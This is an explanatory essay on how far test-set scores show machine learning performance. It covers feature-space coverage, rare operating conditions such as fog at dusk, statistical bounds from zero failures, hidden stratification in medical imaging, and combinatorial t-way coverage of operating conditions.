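# Feature-space coverage and the limits of test sets as evidence of machine learning performance

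## Test sets, data distributions and feature subspaces

Developers usually measure the performance of a machine learning model on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. They run the model on each example, compare its output with the label, and report a score. Because a test set is finite, it may contain very few examples of some kinds of input that the model will receive in use. Developers can look for these gaps by examining feature-space coverage. They describe the inputs by properties, such as weather and lighting, and check which combinations of properties the test set contains.

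Suppose a camera-based detector for a car's emergency brake finds 95% of the pedestrians in a test set of 20,000 street images, drawn at random from *BDD100K* (2020), a collection of about 100,000 labelled driving images. Only 181 images in the collection show fog, so the test set would have about 36 of them. The collection has 7,285 images taken at dawn or dusk. The published counts treat weather and time of day separately and give no figure for fog at dawn or dusk, but if fog is no more common then than at other hours, the test set would have two or three such images. The detector could miss every pedestrian in them and still score 95%.

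### How a test set yields a score

Developers usually divide a single data set at random. They set some examples aside for testing because, as LORIA's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* explains, examples that influenced training or the tuning of a model's settings cannot give a valid estimate of its performance on new ones. BDD100K, for example, has 70,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation (tuning the settings) and 20,000 for testing, according to documentation from the software company Voxel51. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

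Accuracy is the share of examples that the model gets right. It suits a classifier, which assigns one label to each image. It suits a detector badly, because an image has no definite number of places where a pedestrian is absent. Testers of detectors therefore count true positives (TP, pedestrians the detector found), false negatives (FN, pedestrians it missed) and false positives (FP, reports of a pedestrian where there is none). A find normally counts only if the predicted box overlaps the labelled one sufficiently. Then:

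recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

A detector that finds 950 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians has a recall of 0.95 and a false negative rate of 0.05. Each false negative is a person the car may not brake for. Recall ignores false alarms, so testers often report it with precision, TP / (TP + FP), or combine the two into the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

### Training, test and operating distributions

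A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Three of them matter here: the distribution of the training data, that of the test data, and the operating distribution, which is what the system meets in real use. Textbooks tend to treat them as one. The lecture slides in Duke University's *Validation and Testing* posit a single distribution p behind the training, validation and test data and the data seen in deployment. The quantity of interest is then the risk, the average loss of the model h over inputs x and correct answers y drawn from p:

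risk = E[loss(y, h(x))], with (x, y) drawn from p

The loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, since p is unknown, but the average loss on the test set estimates the risk under the distribution the test examples came from. If cars on the road meet a different distribution, the test score can be a sound estimate of that risk and still be a poor estimate of the risk on the road.

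A random split gives the test data the same distribution as the training data, apart from chance variation, but it doesn't bring either closer to the operating distribution. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, then tested them on more clear images and on fog, rain, snow and night images from another collection, ACDC. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, recall for people was 0.592 on the clear test set, 0.529 in fog and 0.390 at night. The clear figure is based on 4,242 labelled people, and there is no reason to distrust it for clear days. The two collections may differ in more than weather and lighting, so the drop at night is probably not all due to darkness.

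Even this wider test has separate sets for fog and night and none for fog in low light. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested that combination, though for detecting vehicles. The study added simulated fog and darkness to 7,481 labelled street images and required three detectors to reach an F1 of at least 0.65. YOLO11s scored highest on the unedited images, with 0.782 against 0.734 and 0.699 for the others. With fog at half strength and low light at full strength, its score fell to 0.643, while the other two still met the requirement. YOLO11s missed by only 0.007, and it passed in more of the 4,201 weather settings than either of the others. But a buyer who relied on the scores from the unedited images would have chosen the only detector that failed in this combination of fog and low light.

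### Features, regions and subspaces

A colour image of the size used in BDD100K consists of almost three million numbers. No test set could cover all the possible combinations, nearly all of which would look like static, so testers need a shorter description of the input. A feature is a measurable property of the input, and a feature space describes each input by its values for a list of features, with one dimension per feature. A region of that space is a set of inputs with similar values, such as "fog at dusk".

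People can define the features by naming conditions they think matter (weather, time of day, type of road) and labeling each image accordingly. Anyone can understand these features, but they include only what somebody thought to label.

They can also come from a network that has learned to summarise each image as a short list of numbers, placing similar images close together in what is often called a latent space. Li and colleagues used a latent space with 32 dimensions to find street scenes that resembled a new one. A latent space needs no hand labelling, but its regions have no names, so somebody has to look at the images to find out what a sparse region contains.

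Testers can instead take the features from the network under test by recording its activations (the outputs of its units) for each image, so the feature space depends on the model. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Sankaran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two classifiers of handwritten digits and one set of 3s and 9s. In one classifier's feature space, the images spread out, and some lie close to the boundary between the two digits. In the other's, they all fall into two tight clusters, so the same images leave that classifier's boundary untested.

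"Subspace" has a strict meaning in linear algebra. Here it means only a selection of features, the few that bear on a given claim. The selection can change the verdict on a test set completely, as the BDD100K counts show:

| Feature | Value | Images in the collection | Expected in a random fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Daytime | 52,511 | 10,502 |
| | Night | 39,986 | 7,997 |
| | Dawn or dusk | 7,285 | 1,457 |
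| Weather | Clear | 53,525 | 10,705 |
| | Overcast | 12,591 | 2,518 |
| | Snowy | 7,888 | 1,578 |
| | Rainy | 7,125 | 1,425 |
| | Partly cloudy | 7,066 | 1,413 |
| | Foggy | 181 | 36 |

Suppose the testers want at least 100 images in every region. The test set meets this threshold in all three time-of-day regions and in five of the six weather regions. Crossing the two features gives 18 regions, but the three foggy ones share about 36 images, so at most 15 regions can meet the threshold. The test set could support a claim about braking at night, but not one about braking in fog.

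### Coverage, completeness and representativeness

The calculation just made is the basic form of a coverage score:

coverage = regions with at least m test examples / all regions

The score depends on the features, how finely the testers divide them into regions, and the required number m, none of which comes from the data. If the testers merged "foggy" with "overcast", coverage by weather would rise to 100% without any new images. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) allows engineers to group parameters to keep the number of combinations manageable, but warns against groupings that hide distinctions relevant to safety.

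Engineers also use "coverage" more loosely. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on AI route planning, cites a general definition of coverage as a "measure of verification completeness" and two quite different measures for automated driving. One is how much of the intended operating conditions the recorded scenarios cover. The other is how much of the recorded driving fits into a catalogue of known scenario types. A catalogue could account for every recorded kilometre even if the recordings include no fog, so it helps to check which measure a reported percentage refers to.

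One might want a test set to be both complete and representative, but these goals conflict. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) defines data as complete if they span the combinations of operating conditions, and representative if they follow the prescribed distribution.

Suppose a pedestrian detector will operate in clear weather 90% of the time, in rain 9.9% and in fog 0.1%, with a recall of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50 respectively. A representative test set of 1,000 pedestrians has 900 in clear weather, 99 in rain and one in fog. Its expected recall is 0.94, the same as in use, but it gives almost no information about recall in fog. A test set split equally between the three conditions has 333 pedestrians in fog and so gives far more information about it, but its overall expected recall is 0.78,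 which is not the recall to expect in use. Testers who know how often each condition occurs in use can reweight the second set's results to recover the 0.94, but reweighting the first set's results can't make up for its lack of pedestrians in fog.

Completeness can also be easy to achieve. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that a single data point can satisfy a common coverage metric for a critical scenario. Even the representative set above is complete by that standard.

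The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants test data for machine learning in aircraft to be both representative and complete, and its 2024 concept paper defines the two properties separately. DIN SPEC 92007, a new specification for test data sets from Germany's national standards body (DIN, 2026), also separates them, giving each its own clause.

### The operational design domain and the safety argument

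Because no test set can include everything, testers judge completeness within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For a car, these might include types of road, weather and hours of the day. In EASA's version, the ODD sets the range and distribution of each operating parameter and takes account of dependencies between parameters. Testers can check both properties against an ODD written that way, but it does not give them a list of tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and says that test cases should cover the essential scenarios.

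EASA calls an input an edge case if it is rare on one parameter of the ODD, and a corner case if it is rare on at least two. Fog at dusk is therefore a corner case wherever both fog and dusk are rare. Novelties are more troubling. EASA uses this term for inputs that lie inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the description included one more parameter. A test set can cover every listed condition and still miss novelties entirely, because the ODD also omits that parameter.

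A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a driving simulator. It follows AMLAS, a six-stage process from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of evidence. These include test results, which must show that the model meets its safety requirements on data that had no influence on its training. The safety case was large even though Borg and colleagues chose a minimal operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work.

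A safety argument might claim that the brake is safe enough within its ODD because the detector's false negative rate stays below some limit there. The support for this claim might be that the rate stayed below the limit on the test set. Inferring the rate in the ODD from the rate on the test set requires a premise about how the two relate. Coverage is evidence for that premise, which is why Stefani and colleagues call sufficient coverage essential to the safety argument.

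### The claim and where it comes from

Sahu and Carlan, of the safety engineering company Edge Case Research, raise the concern that the following sections examine. They write that test data sets may lack "good coverage of the data distribution in the feature subspace", and that consequently there is "little confidence in the performance measured" on them as evidence in safety arguments. They list poor coverage last, after saying that test sets may be biased, imbalanced or unrepresentative of the operating domain, and may contain too few critical scenarios. Because the "consequently" follows the whole list, they do not quite claim that poor coverage alone is enough to undermine a test result. They also do not define "feature subspace" or specify which data distribution they mean.

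Sahu and Carlan cite Mani and colleagues for the point about coverage. Mani and colleagues, whose experiments concern image classifiers and the features in their late layers, however, write of a "feature space", never a subspace, and object that a test set may not cover the distribution "the model is trained on". They list separately the problem that test data may not represent the real world.

The difference matters for safety. A detector trained on clear daytime images, like those of Mahin and colleagues, could have a test set that covers its training distribution thoroughly but contains no fog. That test set would resolve the coverage problem Mani and colleagues describe, but it would be nearly useless for assessing a car whose ODD includes foggy evenings. For that car, the relevant distribution is the operating one, and the relevant features are weather and light.

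## What an average score says about rarely sampled inputs

A failure that occurs only in fog at dusk barely lowers a detector's average score, because those conditions are rare in the test set. We can use simple arithmetic to work out how much a good average proves about such rare inputs, and how many tests we would need to prove more.

Suppose each test is an image with one pedestrian, whom the detector either finds or misses. Accuracy and recall then both equal the share of tests the detector passes. The testers draw 10,000 images at random from the car's operating distribution, and fog at dusk makes up 0.1% of that distribution.

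### The average as a weighted sum

Divide everything the car meets into regions that don't overlap. If region i makes up a share wᵢ of operation, and the detector fails on a share pᵢ of the inputs there, then

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + ... + wₖpₖ

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use a sum of this kind to estimate the reliability of ordinary software.

Fog at dusk contributes 0.001 × p to the sum, so it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the detector finds 95% of pedestrians everywhere else, its accuracy is 95.005% when it finds every pedestrian in fog at dusk and 94.905% when it finds none. Chance variation in a sample of 10,000 is about 0.4 points either way, so nobody could tell these two cases apart by the score.

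A model can have a high average score and still fail completely on rare inputs. For example, two pedestrian detectors could both score 95% if one missed 5% of pedestrians in every condition and the other missed pedestrians only in fifty conditions as rare as fog at dusk. The second detector would miss every pedestrian in those conditions, which together would contain 5% of the pedestrians in the test set.

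### What ten passes prove

The 10,000 random tests will include about ten images of fog at dusk, and usually between 4 and 17. Suppose there are ten and the detector passes them all. If its failure rate in the region is p and the tests are independent, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which that probability has dropped to 5%:

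(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector passes all ten tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 26%. A detector with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the ten tests more than 95% of the time. Ten passes are therefore compatible with a detector that misses one pedestrian in four. A detector that misses one in five would pass all ten tests about 11% of the time.

For larger n, p is approximately 3/n. Taking logarithms gives ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)/n, where ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. They give it for n above 30. At n = 10 it yields 30%, which is a little too high.

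Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to tests for harmful output from AI models, and calculates that it takes 299 clean tests to rule out a rate of 1% and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Those tests all have to fall in the region the claim is about. If testers sample at random, most of their tests fall elsewhere:

| Passes in the region, with no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate there | Random tests needed if the region is 0.1% of operation | Random tests needed if it is 0.01% |
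|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 29 | 10% | 29,000 | 290,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 299,000 | 2,990,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2,995,000 | 29,950,000 |

The last two columns are averages. Testers who want a 95% chance of getting at least 299 images of fog at dusk need about 328,000 random tests. They need more if the detector fails even once. With ten tests, for example, one failure raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

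Ray and Thakkar describe a software safety monitor with a fault that can occur only in a region containing 0.57% of the inputs. Random inputs from the other 99.43% provide no information about how often the fault occurs. Their tool uses a logic solver to prove that the larger region is safe, then samples only from the smaller one. The solver works on programs with integer arithmetic, so it would not help with an image detector, but testers of a detector can still sample only from the region of interest. If they can collect images of fog at dusk on purpose, they need 299 of them instead of 299,000 random images. They can then reweight the results to recover the average.

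If a region makes up 0.01% of operation, 10,000 random tests include one image from it on average. The probability that they include none is 0.9999^10,000, or 37%, and in that case the detector's failure rate in the region could be anything from 0 to 100%. If they include one image and the detector passes, the formula gives an upper limit of 95%. Sahu and Carlan noted that a single data point can satisfy a common coverage metric, so a region can count as covered when the upper limit on its failure rate is still 95%.

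### Estimating how much the sample missed

One empty region of 0.01% matters little to the average, but there may be many of them. Testers can estimate how much of operation lies in all the empty regions together, even though they have no examples from any of them. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws n balls, putting each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will have a colour that has not come up yet. The Good-Turing estimate is

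unseen share ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of colours that came up exactly once.

This works because each ball in the sample can be treated as the next draw after the other n − 1. Its colour is new only if no other ball in the sample shares it, so doing this for every ball gives f₁ new colours in n tries. The estimate is therefore for a sample of n − 1 balls, which makes it slightly too high on average for n balls, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

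For the detector, regions take the place of colours. Suppose 100 rare regions each make up 0.01% of operation, or 1% in total, and all other regions are common. In 10,000 random tests, about 37 of the rare regions get no image, 37 get exactly one and 26 get more. The testers count the 37 regions with one image and estimate the unseen share at 37/10,000, or 0.37%. The true share is 37 × 0.01%, also 0.37%.

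The typical error in this example would be about 0.09 points, but the testers could only know that if they already knew how common the rare regions were. Guarantees that hold for every distribution are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states one, due to McAllester and Ortiz, which for 10,000 samples puts the estimate within about 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is at most 0.6179/n, so the typical error with 10,000 samples is at most about 0.8 points. An error of that size would be small enough for testers worried that a tenth of operation is missing from the test set, but too large for those worried about a few tenths of a percent. Lee and Böhme's search for better estimators reduced the mean squared error to about 80% of Good-Turing's, which is too small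 an improvement to make much difference here.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from regions with no examples to regions with fewer than some required number. It reports that about 95% of operation lies in regions with fewer than five examples, both for movement data from wrist sensors and for the diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions. These figures deserve some caution, partly because Pal and colleagues calculated them from each region's frequency in the sample, without the Good-Turing correction, so a region with no examples has a share of exactly zero. The percentage also depends on how finely they divided the data. With only 275 admissions sorted by detailed diagnosis code, few codes could have reached five examples. When they subdivided the 14 activities in another data set by sensor tilt and movement intensity, which gave 78 regions, the under-sampled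 share rose although the data had not changed. Like a coverage score, the unseen share means little unless the regions correspond to differences that affect the model.

### The argument for random sampling

A serious objection to worrying about coverage at all is that the average score is trustworthy, whatever the coverage, if the test set is a random sample from the operating distribution.

Software engineers debated this question long before it became topical in machine learning. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into classes and test a few from each, much as testers do when they try to cover regions of feature space. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) argues that passing such tests gives little reason to trust a program. One test per class would be enough if all the inputs in a class succeeded or failed together, but testers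 can rarely know that they do. Hamlet and Taylor write that only tests that mimic the distribution of everyday use can give confidence in everyday performance. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes "debug testing", which looks for faults to fix, from "operational testing", which samples inputs as they occur in use. Only operational testing gives a defensible figure for reliability, although debug testing may find more faults.

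The mathematics supports them. A standard bound, which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives from Hoeffding's inequality, holds for any fixed classifier and any distribution, provided that the test examples are independent draws from that distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ failure rate on the test set + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the last term is 1.4 percentage points. The formula does not depend on regions or coverage. If the detector passed all 10,000 tests, the rule of three would give a tighter limit of 0.03% on its overall failure rate, even if no test fell in any rare region. Untested regions do not invalidate these limits because random sampling tends to miss only small regions, which can add little to the overall failure rate.

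Calculating the average region by region can even give a worse answer. Suppose the 10,000 clean tests fall equally into ten equally common regions. Each region then has 1,000 passes and an upper limit of 0.3%. The weighted sum of the ten limits is also 0.3%, ten times the 0.03% limit from the pooled tests. The sum is too pessimistic because it assumes all ten regions are at their limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about the same effect when decision makers combine several rule-of-three limits.

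A low enough overall failure rate also limits the failure rate in individual regions. If the overall rate is below 0.03%, the rate in fog at dusk can't exceed 0.03% / 0.1%, or 30%, which is close to the 26% that the testers got from the ten images. But this only works for very reliable systems. A detector with an overall failure rate of 5% could fail completely in fog at dusk, as the fifty hidden conditions showed.

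The objection is correct when a safety argument only needs to show that the detector will miss at most a certain share of the pedestrians it meets, and the testers have a random sample of those encounters. Poor coverage doesn't weaken that argument. Sahu and Carlan's concern applies when the argument needs to show something else, or when the sample isn't a random sample of those encounters.

### When coverage still matters

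Hamlet and Taylor make an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be so infrequent that nobody discovers them until it is too late. They consider partition testing the only way to look for such failures. Frankl and colleagues say in a footnote that they measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures and leave out the consequences.

Rare inputs can contribute little to the average error but most of the expected harm. In *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, Srivastava (2026) calculates the expected loss from a type of failure as the probability of the failure, times the probability that it leads to harm, times the average severity of that harm. Suppose that a miss in ordinary conditions does one unit of harm on average, because the driver usually sees the pedestrian and brakes. In fog at dusk, which makes up 0.1% of operation, the driver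 can't see the pedestrian either, and the average harm is 100 units. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and all of them in fog at dusk, ordinary conditions contribute about 0.05 units of expected harm per encounter and fog at dusk contributes 0.1, or two thirds of the total. A random sample could still give an unbiased estimate of the total harm, but most of that estimate would depend on about ten images.

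A random fifth of BDD100K is not a random sample of any given fleet's driving. Kaur shows that, in principle, a system could score perfectly on a test set and still almost always fail in use. This could happen if all the failures lie in a region that is almost absent from the test distribution but makes up nearly all of operation. A perfect score therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in operation unless testers have some reason to think that the two distributions are related.

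Test examples may also not be independent. The ten images of fog at dusk might be frames from a single drive, showing the same road, fog and perhaps pedestrian. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and a modest correlation of 0.1, ten images count as about five independent ones. If the model passes on all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is then roughly 45%, rather than 26%. Frames a fraction of a second apart would be much more strongly correlated, and ten of them would count as little more than one image.

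The average is valid for the shares wᵢ at the time of sampling, but those shares can change. Suppose the manufacturer starts selling the car in a coastal city where fog at dusk makes up 2% of driving. If the detector fails completely in those conditions, its accuracy drops by almost two points. Testers could not have predicted this drop from the old average. If they have a separate failure rate for each region, they can recalculate the average with the new shares, as long as fog in the new city resembles fog in the old one. But a rate based on ten images is too imprecise to help much. Testers can make such estimates somewhat more precise with Bayesian methods, which combine the test results for each condition with prior knowledge.

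### Hidden stratification in medical images

The calculations so far assume that testers know which regions to examine. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines models whose labels grouped clinically different cases together. It calls the presence of such unrecognised subsets in the data "hidden stratification".

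A model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures in pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. The model had detected only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures were therefore 13% of the total but about seven of the roughly twelve that the model missed. With so few subtle fractures, the model's true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%.

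Another model was used to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an overall AUC of 0.87, where AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue. Since patients with a drain are already being treated, the model performed worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

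This subgroup wasn't especially rare. About 20% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had no drain, which is plenty to measure a failure rate, and a larger random sample would have produced the same reassuring average. The testers lacked a label for drains, and a coverage score would not have helped unless someone had thought to include that feature.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list the important subclasses in advance and label the test set accordingly, but they may overlook one. They can review a model's errors for patterns, but they may miss one that occurs only a few times. Or an algorithm can group the images and flag any group with many errors. The researchers tried a simple clustering method on the chest X-rays. Drains were present in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error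 cluster, so a person looking through both clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

### Searching for failing subgroups automatically

Later work has focused on algorithms for finding groups on which a model underperforms. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that early methods searched recorded metadata for these groups, while later ones such as Domino look for clusters in learned features, so nobody has to specify the groups in advance.

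Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They trained one classifier to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and another to recognise malignant skin lesions. Using a modified version of Domino, they then sorted each set of images into 15 groups based on the classifier's predictions and features from a separate, general-purpose image network. They fitted the groups on validation images and measured accuracy on a test set.

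For the chest X-rays, most groups had an accuracy of around 90%, but the method consistently found some below 60%. Dividing the same 22,281 test images by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low. For the skin lesions, the method found a group of 738 images on which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. That group was about 1% of the test set, so its errors lowered the average accuracy by only about one percentage point.

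The skin result is less serious than it sounds because nearly all the errors were false alarms, which are harmful but less dangerous than missed cancers. Of the 738 lesions, 721 were benign. At 5% accuracy, the classifier got about 37 right, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 680 benign lesions as malignant. The method also used the classifier's predictions to form the groups. Because malignant lesions were very rare in the data, any group made up mainly of lesions that the classifier flagged would have a low accuracy, so the method may have found little more than the classifier's false alarms.

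Bissoto and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment in which they created the hidden subgroups themselves. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in images with the disease so that the classifier would learn to rely on them. They then treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Analysis by the recorded attribute missed most of the gap in accuracy. The grouping method, which had no labels for either mark, found groups whose accuracy matched that of the hidden subgroups.

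These methods can also miss subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If the network's features no longer reflect that variation, clustering them can't reveal a subgroup that depends on it. The number of groups matters too, and *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb. The chest X-ray test images were split into 15 groups, averaging almost 1,500 images each. A region with 0.1% of the images would have had 22, and would probably have been included in a larger group with a respectable score.

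Using many small groups creates the opposite problem. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses exactly 5% of pedestrians in every condition, and testers divide their 10,000 images into 1,000 regions of ten. About 12 regions will show three or more misses by chance, so the detector will appear to miss at least 30% of pedestrians in each of them. The testers need new images from those regions to tell a real weakness from bad luck.

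## Counting combinations of named operating conditions

Once testers have labelled each image with its conditions, such as rain or night, they can list the combinations that have no images. The number of possible combinations soon exceeds the number of images anyone could collect, so testers often don't try to cover them all. With t-way coverage, a measure from software testing, they check only whether the test set contains every combination of values for each set of t attributes, where t is a small number such as two or three.

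### From attributes to a score

To count combinations, someone must first list the attributes and the values each can take. Carmakers often use classification trees for this, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A tree divides the operating conditions into attributes, such as weather and road type, and each attribute into values.

Suppose the list for a pedestrian detector has only three attributes (rain, night and wind), each either present or absent. With t = 2, there are three pairs of attributes: rain and night, rain and wind, and night and wind. Each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 12 in all. The testers tick off the combinations in each labelled image. An image of a dry, calm day contains three: dry by day, dry and calm, and calm by day. The 2-way coverage is the share of the 12 combinations ticked off across all the images.

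Four well-chosen images are enough for a perfect score:

| Image | Rain | Night | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes |

Each image contributes three combinations and none of them repeats, so the images cover all 12 and their 2-way coverage is 100%. But three yes-or-no attributes allow eight full situations, and the images show only four, so their 3-way coverage is 50%. The test set has no image with rain alone, night alone or wind alone, and none with all three. If the detector fails only when wind drives rain onto the lens in the dark, testing it on these images can't reveal the failure.

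For n attributes with v values each,

number of t-way combinations = C(n, t) × vᵗ

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes out of n. In the example, C(3, 2) × 2² = 3 × 4 = 12. If the attributes have different numbers of values, testers multiply the numbers within each set of t attributes and add up the results. With three values per attribute, the totals grow like this:

| Attributes | Pairs (t = 2) | Triples (t = 3) | Sets of four (t = 4) | Full situations |
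|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 270 | 405 | 243 |
| 10 | 405 | 3,240 | 17,010 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,710 | 30,780 | 392,445 | 3,486,784,401 |

Going from 10 attributes to 20 roughly quadruples the number of pairs but multiplies the number of full situations by 59,049. The number of images needed grows more slowly than the number of pairs, because an image with 20 labelled attributes contains 190 pairs at once. Lanus and Freeman (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the minimum number of examples in a test set designed to cover every pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Images collected on the road cover pairs much less efficiently, because most repeat the same common combinations.

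### Why pairs

The case for small values of t comes from studies of ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of fault reports from several projects, in which tests of all pairs could have detected over 70% of the faults and tests of all triples about 90%. A similar study found that nearly all faults were detectable with t = 6. Covering all pairs can also take far fewer tests than running every configuration. In an example with four components (operating system, browser, network and database), nine of the 34 valid configurations are enough to cover every valid pair.

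These figures describe programs that people wrote, and they don't show that an image detector's failures depend on equally few conditions. Regulators have nevertheless taken up the idea. Stefani and colleagues report that EASA, in one objective of its guidance for machine learning in aircraft, anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether the tests of an autonomous system are adequate, because the usual alternative, measuring which parts of the code the tests run, doesn't apply to many AI components. NIST's suggestion is too strong for claims about average performance alone, since a random sample from operation is enough to support those.

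A large number of tests does not guarantee even pairwise coverage. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes a set of 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables. Engineers had prepared the tests carefully, though not with combinations in mind. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every combination of values. For the other 18%, or roughly 600 pairs, they left out at least one combination.

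The spacecraft figure counts the pairs of variables for which every combination of values appears in the data. Counting pairs of values instead can give a very different score. Lanus and Freeman give an example with four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) and three attributes: hair, live birth, and habitat (ocean or woods). The animals cover 10 of the 12 pairs of values, or 83%. But only one of the three pairs of attributes, hair and habitat, has all four of its combinations, so the spacecraft method would score the same data at 33%.

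The list of missing combinations is often more useful than either score. Here it has two entries: animals that have hair but don't bear live young, and ocean animals that don't bear live young. The platypus has hair and lays eggs, and most fish in the sea lay eggs. Someone who knew only the four animals might have dismissed both combinations as impossible.

### Impossible combinations and required numbers

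Some combinations really are impossible, and a test set shouldn't lose points for lacking them. Others matter so much that one image isn't enough. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, deal with both problems in a measure they call k-projection coverage, where k plays the role of t. For every possible combination c of k conditions, they set a required number of examples. Then:

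coverage = Σ min(examples of c, required number for c) / Σ required number for c

The required numbers come from weights. Experts give each value a weight, and the required number for a combination is normally the product of its weights. Suppose fog has a weight of 3, night has a weight of 2, and clear weather and day have a weight of 1:

| Combination | Required | Images in the test set | Images that count |
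|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Clear night | 2 | 400 | 2 |
| Foggy day | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Foggy night | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The coverage is 7/12, or 58%. The thousand clear days can't make up for the missing foggy nights, because only one clear day counts. If every required number were 1, the same test set would have 100% coverage.

The weights express relative importance and have no statistical meaning of their own. Six foggy nights would satisfy the requirement, but if the system passes on all six, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 39%. Multiplying weights also requires many more images as k grows, since three conditions with a weight of 10 each require 1,000. Cheng and colleagues allow testers to add the weights or take the largest one instead.

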